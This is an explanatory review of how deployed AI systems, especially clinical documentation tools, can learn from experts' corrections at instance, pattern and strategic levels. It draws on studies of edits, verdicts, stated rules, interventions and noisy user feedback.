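# Learning from expert corrections in deployed AI systems: instance-level, pattern-level and strategic-level feedback

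## The setting and the three levels of correction

Learning from expert corrections means using them to improve an AI system that people already use. An expert correction is anything a domain expert does or says that shows an output was wrong or how it should have been. For example, a doctor changes a dose in a drafted letter, or a lawyer tells the software team that a contract checker keeps missing the same kind of clause. These two corrections call for quite different changes, and neither alters the system by itself.

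The system is a deployed model, meaning a trained model in real use, whose outputs people act on. A model is a very large formula, which here turns clinical notes into a draft letter. Its output depends on its weights, the numbers in the formula that training sets. During training, a program compares the model's outputs with examples of good ones and adjusts the weights a little at a time to bring the two closer. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights of an existing model further by training it on new examples, such as one hospital's own letters. To check whether this helped, developers test the model on a held-out set, a collection of cases they keep out of every update, because a model may do well on its training examples merely by memorising them.

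### Why the weights stay fixed between releases

Deployed AI systems mostly do not learn from each correction the way a junior colleague would. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) write in *Learning on the Job* that a deployed agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) is in practice as capable on its last day as on its first. They attribute this to the difficulty of changing the weights. An organisation needs computing infrastructure for training, risks catastrophic forgetting (in which a model loses old abilities as it gains new ones), and has to repeat its evaluation and safety checks for every update. Tablan and his co-authors work for a company that makes an external memory for models with fixed weights, so they have a reason to stress these difficulties.

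*In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same problem, though it proposes a different remedy. It treats the loss of certification as a bigger drawback of updating a released model than the computing time. After release, a model gathers a benchmark report, a red-team review (in which testers try to make it misbehave), integration tests and, increasingly, an outside sign-off, all of which refer to one exact file. Changing the weights by any of the usual methods produces a different file, so someone has to repeat that work. Liu and colleagues instead write new facts into the rounding gaps of a compressed model, so that the released file can still be recovered exactly. They do not claim that the old validation carries over, because the updated model behaves differently from the one that was tested.

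In medicine, the law also restricts changes to deployed systems. By June 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or authorised over 1,500 devices that use machine learning. According to *AEGIS*, a proposal for governing medical AI that changes after sale, such devices are generally locked once they reach the market, and any later modification needs controlled validation and regulatory assessment. *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* explains that China's regulator does not allow a medical device to keep learning while in use, and that it treats retraining on new data as a major change if performance shifts by a statistically significant amount. In the European Union, an update can trigger a new conformity assessment, in which the maker shows that the device meets the law. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*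 reports that the resulting cost and documentation often lead makers to sell a static model.

Under a predetermined change control plan, the maker sets out in advance which changes it intends to make and how it will test them, and may then make them without a new application. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes one such update to Fibresolve, a device that helps diagnose lung scarring. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity and specificity (the shares of sick and healthy patients it classifies correctly). The test set was locked and shared no patients with the training data, so it was a held-out set in the strict sense. But such a plan covers only changes the maker could anticipate, and an expert's correction is often valuable because nobody anticipated it.

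Some companies outside medicine retrain their models continually. Code suggestions don't need a regulator's approval, and Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* describes how the company retrains a coding model on billions of tokens (fragments of text) from user interactions, with a new checkpoint (saved set of weights) every five hours.

### Who makes the corrections, and where they go

The person who corrects the system often has to sign the result. In *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians in California who used ambient AI, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. The clinicians fixed plain errors, such as a draft that attributed a spouse's transplant to the patient. They also changed statements that were too confident, and one had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead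 of a flat denial. Seventeen of the 30 mentioned the accuracy of the record, and 26 mentioned making the notes more professional and quicker to review.

Those numbers count the people who raised a theme, so they are a poor guide to how often people make each kind of edit. The same group's *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* examined 200 encounters and found the opposite emphasis. Edits to orders for tests and procedures (40.0%), symptoms (30.3%) and prescriptions (27.3%) were far more frequent than edits to language style (7.2%). In both studies, the reasons for edits were mixed, so a changed sentence does not prove that the model made a mistake.

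Changed sentences are plentiful. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) covers 62,811 AI-drafted sections of clinical notes, from which clinicians deleted 216,199 sentences and to which they added 165,939. On average, each section had more than three deletions and between two and three insertions. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Actionable Feedback* that such edits accumulate through routine paperwork, without anyone having to ask for them.

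Yet little of this changes the systems. Tablan and colleagues say that today's agents discard nearly all their opportunities to learn. They give no figure, but counts of deliberate feedback are consistent with their claim. In 40,000 sessions with AI assistants, *UXBench* (2026) found 65 explicit dislikes (0.16%), compared with 10,337 cases in which users repeated their request and 4,773 in which they rephrased it. Professionals seem to give deliberate feedback hardly more often than these ordinary users. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that software developers who used a coding assistant for nine weeks rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns (0.6%). *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports that in a hospital pilot designed to evaluate the safety of AI-drafted notes, physicians filled in the evaluation for 356 of 7,545 notes (4.7%).

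Part of the trouble is that experts who do take the time to give feedback see little or no response. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) describes interfaces that gave no sign, or only a faint one, that feedback had arrived. When researchers asked participants what it would mean if a filled thumb icon turned blank again after a second click, some assumed a glitch and others worried that the system had not recorded their feedback. *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time* (2026), a position paper, criticises the ad hoc or manual way in which many organisations gather and filter feedback. An edit saved in a patient's record helps that patient, but unless somebody builds a path from the record back to the model, the next draft will repeat the error and another doctor will have to correct it. Guo and colleagues recommend "controlled learning from prior edits"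 for this reason.

### Three levels of correction

The right design for such a path depends on the kind of correction it has to carry. In an invented example, a hospital uses a language model to draft discharge summaries, the letters that tell a patient's family doctor what happened during a stay and what should happen next. The model works from the notes, test results and medication charts in the patient's record. A ward doctor reads the draft, edits it, signs it and sends it.

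A ward doctor sees that a draft letter lists a patient's bisoprolol, a heart medicine, at 5 mg a day. The dose on the chart is 2.5 mg, so she changes the number. This is instance-level feedback, a correction to a single output. Only that letter has to change, which takes seconds, or a few days if it has already gone out and the hospital has to trace and replace it.

Some weeks later the hospital pharmacist compares forty drafts with the medication charts. The drafts list what patients should take, but they regularly omit medicines that doctors stopped during the stay. If the ward stopped a patient's ibuprofen because of failing kidneys, the patient may well start taking it again at home. The pharmacist's finding is pattern-level feedback, a correction about a class of cases that the system handles wrongly in the same way. Correcting these forty letters would not fix later ones, so the hospital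 has to change how the system treats the whole class, with a written instruction, an automatic check or new training examples. It also has to test the change, so the work takes days to weeks.

Then the family doctors complain that the summaries, though accurate and now including the stopped medicines, run to four pages. They need a list of actions, such as repeating the kidney test within a week or chasing the missing scan report. The system produces complete summaries, as its developers intended. Strategic-level feedback is a correction about what the system is for, meaning its objective, its inputs, its trade-offs or where people use it. The hospital may have to rewrite its definition of a good summary, and the tests based on it, before anyone changes the model. This takes weeks to months, mostly because ward doctors, family doctors and managers have to agree.

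These faults are plausible, since letters written without AI have similar ones. According to *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports*, more than fifteen years of research has found that conventional discharge reports are often incomplete, late or missing a workable plan for after discharge.

The division into three levels is a working convention and the times are approximate, but the levels differ in more than size. Different people can notice each fault. The ward doctor can see a wrong dose on her screen. A missing medicine leaves no trace on the page, so only someone who compares many letters with many charts will notice it. The family doctors' complaint comes from people who never open the editing screen, so a hospital that collects only ward doctors' edits will miss it, however many it collects. Repairs at one level can also cause problems at another.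 For example, adding the stopped medicines was right, but it made the letters longer.

The hospital can also easily place a correction at the wrong level. The bisoprolol error could be a slip in one letter, or it could be the first sign that the system misreads half-tablets everywhere. A correction's scope is the set of future cases to which it should apply, and experts rarely state it because they are busy with the patient at hand. If the hospital judges the scope too narrowly, the error comes back, but judging it too widely leads to overgeneralisation, which means applying a correction to cases outside its scope, and may spoil letters that were fine.

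### How a remark becomes a change in the model

The closest published scheme has two levels, while the hospital example has three. *Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates* (Chen, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) reviews how practitioners, the people who build and maintain a model, can use feedback from doctors, lawyers or officials. Observation-level feedback is about how the model should behave on a few specific cases. Domain-level feedback is high-level and conceptual, and the practitioner has to translate it. The 2023 journal version illustrates both with a radiologist. Drawing a box around the fracture in one X-ray is observation-level feedback, and describing which region matters in every X-ray is domain-level feedback. The radiologist doesn't need to know anything about the model to give either kind.

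What the practitioner can do with the feedback follows from the formula for supervised training, that is, training on examples with known answers:

$$\hat{\theta} = \underset{\theta \in \Theta}{\arg\min} \sum_{(x,y) \in \mathcal{D}} \mathcal{L}(x, y; \theta)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of pairs $(x, y)$, where $x$ is an input and $y$ is the right answer. In the invented hospital, $x$ would be a patient's record and $y$ the letter that the doctor signed. The model's weights are $\theta$, and $\Theta$ is the set of all values the practitioner allows for them. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the right answer. Training searches for the weights that minimize the total loss over the dataset, and the result is $\hat{\theta}$. A single correction tends to have little effect on training because it changes only one term of this total, as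 when a doctor corrects the dose of bisoprolol in one of 50,000 letters.

The practitioner can change the dataset, the loss function or the parameter space $\Theta$ in the formula, and this choice forms the scheme's second axis. With two levels of feedback, this makes six combinations, and one remark may fit several of them. Chen and colleagues show this with a model that predicts whether a project proposal will get funding. A public official asks that the likelihood of funding increase with the population served, which is a monotonic relation.

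An example with invented numbers illustrates the three routes. Suppose the model computes a score, $w_1 \times \text{population} + w_2 \times \text{cost} + b$, and a higher score means a higher probability of funding. Small towns happened to do well in the past, so training has produced $w_1 = -0.3$, and a larger population lowers a proposal's score.

The practitioner can change the dataset by adding or removing cases. She might add pairs of proposals that are identical except for population, marking the one with the larger population as funded and the other as refused. Training on enough of these pairs raises $w_1$, but is not guaranteed to raise it above zero.

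She changes the loss by adding a penalty, giving $\mathcal{L}' = \mathcal{L} + \lambda \mathcal{R}$. The term $\mathcal{R}$ measures how badly the model breaks the official's rule, for instance by the size of $w_1$ whenever it is negative, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight relative to fitting the data. If $\lambda$ is small, the model may still break the rule to fit the old data.

To change the parameter space, the practitioner restricts training to settings with $w_1 \geq 0$, so the predicted likelihood of funding cannot fall as population grows. But if a negative value would still fit the data better, training will normally settle at exactly $w_1 = 0$, where population has no effect on the prediction. The official asked for the likelihood to rise with population. To ensure that, the practitioner would have to require a minimum positive slope, and she has to ask the official for a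 figure because the official never gave one. Chen and colleagues concede that it is unclear how to find the right new dataset, loss or parameter space, and they expect practitioner and expert to go back and forth.

Chen and colleagues' second example, about a lawyer and a model that predicts reoffending, suggests that the domain and observation levels are less distinct than they sound. When the lawyer says that a certain factor usually matters little, the remark counts as domain-level, and the practitioner can generate data in which the factor has no connection with the outcome, or penalise the model for relying on it. When the lawyer says that the dataset has too few people from a minority group, the remark is about the whole dataset, but Chen and colleagues classify it as observation-level because the natural response is to collect or reweight individual cases. The label seems to depend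 more on what the practitioner does next than on what the lawyer said. When the lawyer has only "a general sense of what the model should not do", the practitioner must first draw out usable feedback, for example by asking which of two defendants the model should treat more leniently.

According to the 2023 version, an expert's statement of a rule may make no difference late in training if the model has already learned the rule from plenty of labelled data. The same holds when the expert cares only about accuracy on cases like those in the training data, since ordinary training already optimizes for that.

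For the invented hospital, the scheme fits the wrong dose and the stopped medicines well enough, and only partly fits the family doctors' complaint. A practitioner could express "shorter, with actions first" as a new loss or a new set of example letters, but someone must first decide that this is now the goal. The most drastic strategic correction is an expert's advice that no model is appropriate in the setting at hand. Chen and colleagues call this important but expressly set it aside. Their three updates all produce new weights, so the formula does not cover a hospital that leaves a language model's weights alone and instead changes the written instructions or adds a correction store, a searchable record of past corrections or rules that the system consults.

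### Other divisions and other names

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes another framework, which starts from who has the power to act and divides human oversight of AI into at least three layers. In real-time oversight, people watch single outputs and stop, change or override them before harm occurs. In systemic oversight, people look at many cases over time and recalibrate, retrain or redesign the system, or change the work around it. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts.

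Their worked example is software that looks for bleeding in CT scans of the head. The reporting radiologist monitors continuously and may override or ignore any output. Senior radiologists, safety teams and system designers review the aggregate figures weekly or monthly, and they may order retraining, restrict the software to certain uses or suspend it. Regulators and compliance officers work through periodic audits and incident reports, and they can withdraw approval. (The framework's general definition has compliance officers monitoring in real time, which sits oddly with periodic audits.)

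The timescales resemble those of the three levels of correction, but the framework groups corrections differently. Retraining a model that misses one kind of bleed answers a pattern-level correction, and restricting where the hospital uses the software answers a strategic one, yet both belong to the systemic layer because the same people have the authority for both. The framework also shows, as a classification of remarks may not, that a radiologist who notices a pattern can override today's output and pass the observation on but has no power to retrain the model. If nobody in the systemic layer takes up the observation, the radiologist's overrides only correct individual outputs.

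The names of the levels vary from author to author, even where the idea is the same. In teaching slides at Stanford, Yang, in *Human in the Loop*, takes over the two levels of Chen and colleagues and adds the labels "local" for observation-level and "global" for domain-level. Yang warns that global feedback has larger effects, since one rule can label over 10,000 examples, so a thoughtless one does more damage. With local feedback the system has to infer the goal from small tweaks, and the inference can be wrong. The three corrections from the invented hospital would go by roughly these names:

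| Correction | Level | Chen and colleagues | Yang | Gaube and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dose in this letter is wrong | Instance | Observation | Local | Real-time |
| Drafts omit stopped medicines | Pattern | Domain | Global | Systemic |
| Family doctors need a list of actions | Strategic | Domain, once somebody has settled the new goal | Global, on the same condition | Systemic |

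## What to ask of the expert: verdicts, edits, answers and reasons

An organisation that wants to learn from its experts has to decide what feedback to ask for. A doctor can give a thumbs-down in a second, but a written explanation takes time she needs for patients. In *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems*, a survey of systems in which people work alongside AI agents, Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025) find a trade-off between effort and information in every type of feedback. Ratings are easy to collect but give little idea of how to improve, while edits are highly informative but take more effort. The researchers call people who give only ratings "lazy" users, which seems unfair to a doctor who has no time to give more.

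The table lists eight signals, roughly from least to most informative. Most entries were written with the invented hospital's discharge letters in mind. The learner is either the model or the correction store it consults.

| Signal | What the learner gets | What stays open | Cost to the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Whether the letter is acceptable | What is wrong, and what would be right | One click |
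| Ranking | Which of several drafts is best | Whether the best one is good enough | Reading all the drafts |
| Edit | The draft and the version the doctor left | Why she changed it | Little extra, if she has to fix the letter anyway |
| Verified answer | A letter or a dose that somebody has checked | Where the model went wrong | Working out the case in full |
| Marked region | Where the fault is | What the fault is | A few seconds of highlighting |
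| Stated reason | Why the draft is wrong | Which other cases the reason covers | A sentence or two |
| Stated rule | What to do in a whole class of cases | Exceptions that nobody thought of | Careful thought about the class |
| Takeover of control | When the system was failing, and how the expert rescued it | Which earlier step caused the trouble | Constant attention |

The order is approximate. For instance, a marked region alone gives less information than a full answer, but an expert can add a marked region to any of the signals listed above it.

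### How much information a verdict carries

Information theory measures answers in bits. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit if both answers were equally likely beforehand, and less if one of them was the likelier. If experts accept a share $p$ of a system's outputs, a verdict carries on average

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p) \log_2 (1-p)$$

bits. This is 1 bit at $p = 0.5$, the most that a verdict can carry, and about 0.47 bits at $p = 0.9$. In the second case each acceptance carries only 0.15 bits, because everyone expected it. A rejection carries 3.3 bits, but only one verdict in ten is a rejection.

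Suppose a model picks one of 1,000 billing codes for each hospital stay. If all the codes are equally likely, an expert who names the right one supplies $\log_2 1000$, or about 10 bits. An expert who only rejects a wrong code leaves 999 candidates, so identifying the right one still takes nearly 10 bits.

In practice, a model that is fit for use is usually right, so the codes are not equally likely. Suppose its code is right in 90% of cases and the other 999 codes share the remaining 10% evenly. A verdict then provides an average of 0.47 bits of information. If the expert also names the right code after each rejection, the average rises to $0.47 + 0.1 \times \log_2 999$, or about 1.47 bits. This roughly triples the information and requires extra work in only one case in ten, which is a good argument for asking for the right code whenever the expert rejects the model's.

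Ranking two drafts provides at most 1 bit of information, while ranking four provides up to 4.6 bits because four drafts have 24 possible orders. But the expert has to read all four, and the top-ranked draft may contain the same wrong dose as the others.

Bits count the possibilities an answer rules out, whether or not they matter. Another measure is how many attempts a learner needs to get the task right. Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, work this out for a learner that has to find a hidden chain of reasoning steps. If the chain has 6 steps with 10 options each (the numbers are invented) and the expert says only whether the whole chain is right, the learner may have to try all $10^6$ chains. If the expert marks the first wrong step, the learner can settle one step at a time with at most 10 tries for each, or about 60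 in all. If the expert also corrects that step, about 6 rounds are enough, and if the expert gives the full answer, one round is enough.

For $L$ steps with $|S|$ options each, the four difficulties scale as $|S|^L$, $|S|L$, $L$ and 1. This is a worst case, in which the learner starts with no information about which steps are plausible. A trained language model starts with good guesses, so the differences should be much smaller in practice. The calculation also assumes that the learner can interpret the feedback and that the feedback is not misleading on average.

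### Verdicts against corrections on banking tasks

Tablan and colleagues measured the difference on 97 banking tasks from τ-bench, a public test of AI agents. In each task, the agent talks to a simulated customer, has to find the bank's rules in about 700 policy documents, and changes records in a database. It succeeds only if the database ends up in the right state. The agent attempted every task four times with fixed weights, so it could carry lessons between attempts only through a correction store, which started empty.

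After each attempt, the agent wrote a lesson into the store. In the verdict condition, it knew only whether it had succeeded. It could record an action that had worked, but after a failure it could record only what to avoid. In the correction condition, it also received the verified sequence of actions after each failure and a list of where its own actions had differed. From these it wrote a rule such as "when the customer does this, then do that". The baseline agent had no store and searched the same policy documents.

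| Measure | No memory | Verdicts | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large: success rate in a single trial | 0.064 | 0.103 | 0.170 |
| Mistral Large: tasks solved at least once, of 97 | 13 | 16 | 32 |
| Mistral Large: tasks solved, of the 84 that the baseline never solved | 0 | 5 | 22 |
| Mistral Large: share of successes repeated in the next trial | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 5: success rate in a single trial | 0.248 | not run | 0.397 |

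Corrections helped Mistral Large, a model that organisations can run on their own computers, far more than verdicts did. They also helped Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, solve 28 of the 57 tasks that it had never solved without them. Each model did better with the other's finished store than with no memory. Mistral Large reached 0.289 with the rules that Claude Sonnet 5 had written, compared with 0.170 with its own.

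The gains came from repeating the same task. In the first round, Mistral Large solved 9 tasks with corrections and 6 without memory, a difference that could be due to chance. By the fourth round it solved 23 with corrections. The agent attempted all 97 tasks in each round before starting the next, so by late in the first round the store already held lessons from dozens of other tasks, but these made little difference. Tablan and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark, in which each task depends on its own rule. The experiment therefore shows instance-level learning but provides little evidence about pattern-level learning. A correction also cannot help the first customer who has a given problem. In every condition, Mistral Large solved 3.1% of the tasks on all four attempts.

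After Mistral Large solved a task, it solved it again in the next trial 88% of the time with verdicts and 65% of the time with corrections. The gap is partly due to the two figures covering different tasks. With verdicts, the agent mostly solved tasks that it could sometimes solve without any memory, and such tasks are easier to repeat. With corrections, it also solved many that it couldn't solve without memory, and it repeated only 13 of 23 successes on those. But the mix of tasks can't explain the whole gap, because on the 13 tasks that the baseline could solve, the agent repeated 20 of 22 successes with verdicts and 15 of 20 with corrections.

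Overgeneralisation may explain some of the rest. Tablan and colleagues remark that a rule general enough to transfer to another model is also general enough to misfire on a situation that merely looks similar. But the numbers are small, and the 95% interval for the gap runs from 2 to 47 percentage points. Corrections also produced more repeated successes in absolute terms, 28 against 23.

The experiment tested corrections under easier conditions than a real workplace would offer. The feedback came from the benchmark's own answer key and was never wrong, whereas experts make mistakes, reply late or don't reply at all. Every task also came back three times. Tablan and colleagues ran each condition only once, and they sell the memory system they tested.

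### Edits, full answers and marked regions

An expert who rejects a draft can repair it or write a new answer from scratch. Both give the learner something correct to imitate, but the repaired draft may teach more. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, compared the two on mathematics problems. In self-distillation, a model makes its predictions twice, once from the question alone and once from the question plus some feedback. Training then pulls the first set of predictions towards the second, so that the model keeps the benefit when the feedback is gone. For each token $y_t$ of the model's original answer, the training signal is

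$$A_t = \log \pi(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t}) - \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the question, $c$ the feedback, $y_{<t}$ the answer up to that point and $\pi$ the probability that the model gives the token. If a token had a probability of 0.8 without the feedback and 0.2 with it, $A_t$ is about $-1.4$, and training makes the token less likely.

When the feedback was a reference solution, $A_t$ was negative almost everywhere, even for entirely correct answers. The reference used different notation and phrasing, so the model learned to change its style along with its errors. When the feedback copied the model's correct steps word for word and rewrote only the wrong ones, the negative values clustered around the mistake. Writing "this step is correct" without copying the step wasn't enough, because the model's predictions then drifted away from its own correct wording.

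The model solved an average of 35.8% of test problems with the step-by-step corrections, 30.6% with reference solutions and 19.7% with verdicts alone. The gap between the first two was measured on only 30 test problems, and Kara and Ersoy report each method's best result from any point in training. The verdict condition also used a different training method, so its low score can't be attributed only to the type of feedback. The corrections were written by a larger AI model that could see the reference solution.

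If the result holds outside mathematics, it favours ordinary edits. A doctor who changes one dose and leaves the rest of the letter alone has produced this kind of correction without trying to. The hospital only has to save the draft with the final version, since the signed letter alone doesn't show what she changed. Even the two versions together don't show why she made a change, since clinicians edit for style as well as accuracy.

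A marked region narrows down where the fault is. It is useful when an expert can point to a fault more easily than explain it, as with the radiologist's box around the fracture. Developers can also use marked regions in training, by penalising a model for relying on the wrong part of the image.

### Reasons and rules

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested how much a reason adds to a verdict. They took a strong model's answers to hard questions about programming, mathematics and logic, and had another model plant one error in each. In one example, it removed the condition from a database command, so that the command deleted every account instead of only the inactive ones. The second model also wrote three versions of the feedback, one to say that the answer was wrong, one to identify the error, and one to explain how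 to fix it.

Qwen3-8B, a small model, repaired 49.2% of the answers with no feedback, 59.5% when told only that there was an error, 65.9% when told what the problem was and 80.8% when given the fix. Under the same four conditions, Gemini 3 Flash, a much stronger model, repaired 86.3%, 89.7%, 92.8% and 95.6%, though it had also planted the errors, which may have made them easier for it to find. So telling a model only that an answer is wrong is useful if the model can look for the error itself, and a stronger model needs less detail from the expert.

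These models were repairing an existing answer. To get the next case right, a learner also has to work out which cases the correction applies to. Appelgren and Lascarides (2023), in *Learning Manner of Execution from Partial Corrections*, study this with a simulated teacher and an abstract version of wiping a table, where almonds must be wiped up gently and marker ink firmly. The learner sees a coloured shape and chooses how fast and how forcefully to act on it. The teacher may state a full rule, such as "no, when you see red squares do it gently", or give only a partial correction, such as "no, gently".

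A partial correction such as "No, gently" on a red square leaves it unclear whether the learner should be gentle with red squares, everything red or all squares. The learner therefore counts the evidence for ($\alpha$) and against ($\beta$) each candidate rule, and its belief in a rule is $\alpha / (\alpha + \beta)$. The correction raises $\alpha$ for all three candidates. If the teacher later says "yes" to a forceful action on a red circle, that raises $\beta$ for the rule about everything red.

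When the teacher stated the rules in full, the learner made on average 5 mistakes in 100 situations, compared with 10 for a learner that understood only "yes" and "no". When the teacher stated half of the rules only partially, they made 11 and 16 mistakes. The second set of rules was also harder, since random guessing led to 31 mistakes instead of 16. Approval helped too, as a learner that ignored every "yes" made 7 mistakes with full rules and 13 with partial ones.

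The ward doctor's change from 5 mg to 2.5 mg is a partial correction of this sort. "The chart says half a tablet" would be a reason that also applies to every other patient who takes half-tablets. A stated rule is even broader, but the simulated teacher in the experiment never stated a false one, whereas a real expert may well forget an exception.

### Takeovers and silence

Some experts supervise a system while it acts and take control when it fails. The simplest way to learn from them is to ask what they would have done at every moment, but this exhausts them. In *Learning from Interventions*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) let a human driver watch a self-driving car and take the wheel only when needed. Their method, Expert Intervention Learning, uses three kinds of evidence. While the driver does nothing, the method treats the car's position and action as good enough. When the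 driver takes over, the method treats this as a sign that the car had got into a bad state. The driver's actions from then until they hand back control show how to recover.

The learner turns this evidence into constraints on its value function, which estimates how well things will go after each action. Estimates for the quiet stretches must be on the good side of a threshold, and estimates for the moments before a takeover must be on the bad side. The car learned to avoid collisions from scratch using about one minute of expert driving, not counting the time the driver spent watching. The method aims only for driving good enough not to need a takeover.

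*MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) goes further and models when people choose to intervene, so that the learner can learn from both takeovers and their absence. This seems wise, because takeovers can be poor examples. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people with experience of remote robot control supervised a simulated robot during its training. They sensibly tended to step in when it stopped making progress, but their own action was better than the robot's in only 51.8–69.9% of corrections, according to a reference estimate of each action's value. As *RLIF* (2023) points out, an expert may rightly see that a robot is failing without being able to do the task well. Similarly, a family doctor can tell that a discharge letter is useless without being able to write a better one.

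The lack of a correction is harder to interpret when a doctor reviews drafted letters than when a driver supervises a car, because the driver watches the road the whole time but the doctor may sign a letter she has barely read. Suppose that 10 of every 100 drafts contain an error, that doctors catch 80% of the errors in the letters they read carefully, and that they never edit a correct letter. If they read every letter carefully, they catch 8 errors, and 2 of the 92 unedited letters (2.2%) are wrong. If they read only half carefully and skim the rest without catching anything, they catch 4 errors, and 6 of the 96 unedited letters (6.3%) are wrong. A system that treats every unedited letter as a good example would learn to imitate these errors. Even a careful reader may miss an error because the draft has swayed her judgement (anchoring).

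*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) describes two related problems with data from chat assistants. A satisfied user may not copy the answer or give any other positive signal, so a missing signal doesn't mean the answer was bad. Some answers also attract more reactions than others, whatever their quality. In the hospital, a wrong dose in the first line would probably draw more edits than the same mistake on page four.

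### How noisy ordinary feedback is

Chat logs contain far more feedback than any group of experts could write, but researchers disagree about how much of it is usable. For *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a model classify 10,000 follow-up messages from real conversations. About 82% expressed no view of the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. Some complaints were unjustified, because the assistant had rightly refused a dangerous request. They used such follow-up messages to train a reward model, which scores answers to guide the training of other models. In a dataset of about 186,000, they corrected 572 labels that came from unjustified complaints about refusals. This raised the reward model's accuracy from 28.5% to 90.4% on cases where refusal was right, but lowered it from 97.0% to 72.0% on harmless requests that deserved an answer.

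Praise can mislead as well. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found users who praised a model for complying with a jailbreak, an attempt to talk it out of its safety rules. They also trained small models on answers that a stronger model had rewritten in response to users' complaints. One of them, Vicuna-7B, improved from 6.09 to 6.86 on MT-Bench, which has short questions, but fell from 26.0 to 23.4 on WildBench, which has longer and more complex ones. Training on answers the stronger model wrote without seeing the complaints raised both scores, to 6.38 and 28.0. The WildBench score may have fallen because a model that learns to guess at unspoken wishes follows precise instructions less closely.

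Don-Yehiya and colleagues reply that the evaluation is largely at fault. Such studies often let an AI judge choose the better of two answers. They examined real conversations where, by their measure, only the answer written with the user's feedback had fixed the problem. The judge preferred that answer in just 34% of cases for the stronger model and 54% for the weaker one, and tended to reward style over substance. However, their measure agreed only weakly with human annotators on real conversations (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement was much better on the planted errors, at 0.81, and the judge picked the right answer there in 54.6% of cases for the stronger model and 80.9% for the weaker one.

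*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) shows that even unfiltered follow-up messages from users can help. The paper applies self-distillation to 14,000 conversations, using the user's next message as the feedback. An irrelevant message hardly changes the model's predictions, so it adds little to the training signal. Qwen3-8B improved on all five tests, for instance from 83.9% to 85.0% at following instructions. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved on two but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on hard questions.

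Much of what looks like noise is feedback with a narrow scope. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' sample of real conversations, only 47.9% of the comments applied to everyone who might ask the same question. The rest applied more narrowly, as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan. Professionals make such corrections too. A ward doctor may cut a paragraph because the family doctor who will read it already knows the patient, and the edit looks just like one that corrects an error.

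## Sorting corrections before using them

An edit pair consists of the model's draft and the expert's edited version. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) argues that developers can fine-tune the model on the edited versions because people typically edit an unsatisfactory response to fix its deficiencies. But experts also edit for many other reasons, so edit pairs may need sorting before they are used as training data.

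Doctors also rewrite each other's work. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, physicians revised summaries of hospital stays to meet a quality standard. On average, they changed 31.5% of the text when an AI had written it and 44.8% when a physician had.

The amount of editing also depends heavily on the editor. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a hospital pilot in which the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another. Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*, sorted 207 clinicians by how much everyday language they removed from AI drafts. Four changed nothing, 175 made moderate changes (averaging a net 16.5 fewer everyday terms) and 28 made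 very large ones (133.2 fewer). Specialty did not explain the difference. If every clinician wrote the same number of notes, the 28 heavy editors would account for more than half of the reduction, and a model trained on everyone's edits would mostly learn those 28 clinicians' preferences.

Some edits serve readers outside medicine. A neurosurgeon told Guo and colleagues that insurers may approve an operation only if the note documents, for instance, a certain number of weeks of physical therapy, so the surgeon makes sure the history includes them. Other edits are mistakes. In *Editing with AI*, nine eye doctors answered patients' questions about cataract surgery. Telling the AI what to change took them less effort than editing the text themselves, but it introduced errors.

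### The sorting procedure

An organisation can sort its experts' edits in five steps:

1. Split each edit into single intentions.
2. Ask whether the model had the information that the edit relies on.
3. Ask whether other experts would make the same change.
4. Ask whether the fault recurs.
5. Send the correction to a level, or leave it out.

In the invented hospital, a draft letter contains the sentence "The patient had pneumonia and should continue antibiotics at home." The ward doctor replaces it with "Probable pneumonia. Amoxicillin 500 mg three times a day until Friday. Daughter will help with tablets." She makes four changes. She lowers the certainty of the diagnosis because the notes call it probable. She copies the drug, dose and end date from the chart. She adds something the daughter told her in the corridor, and she writes in the clipped style she prefers.

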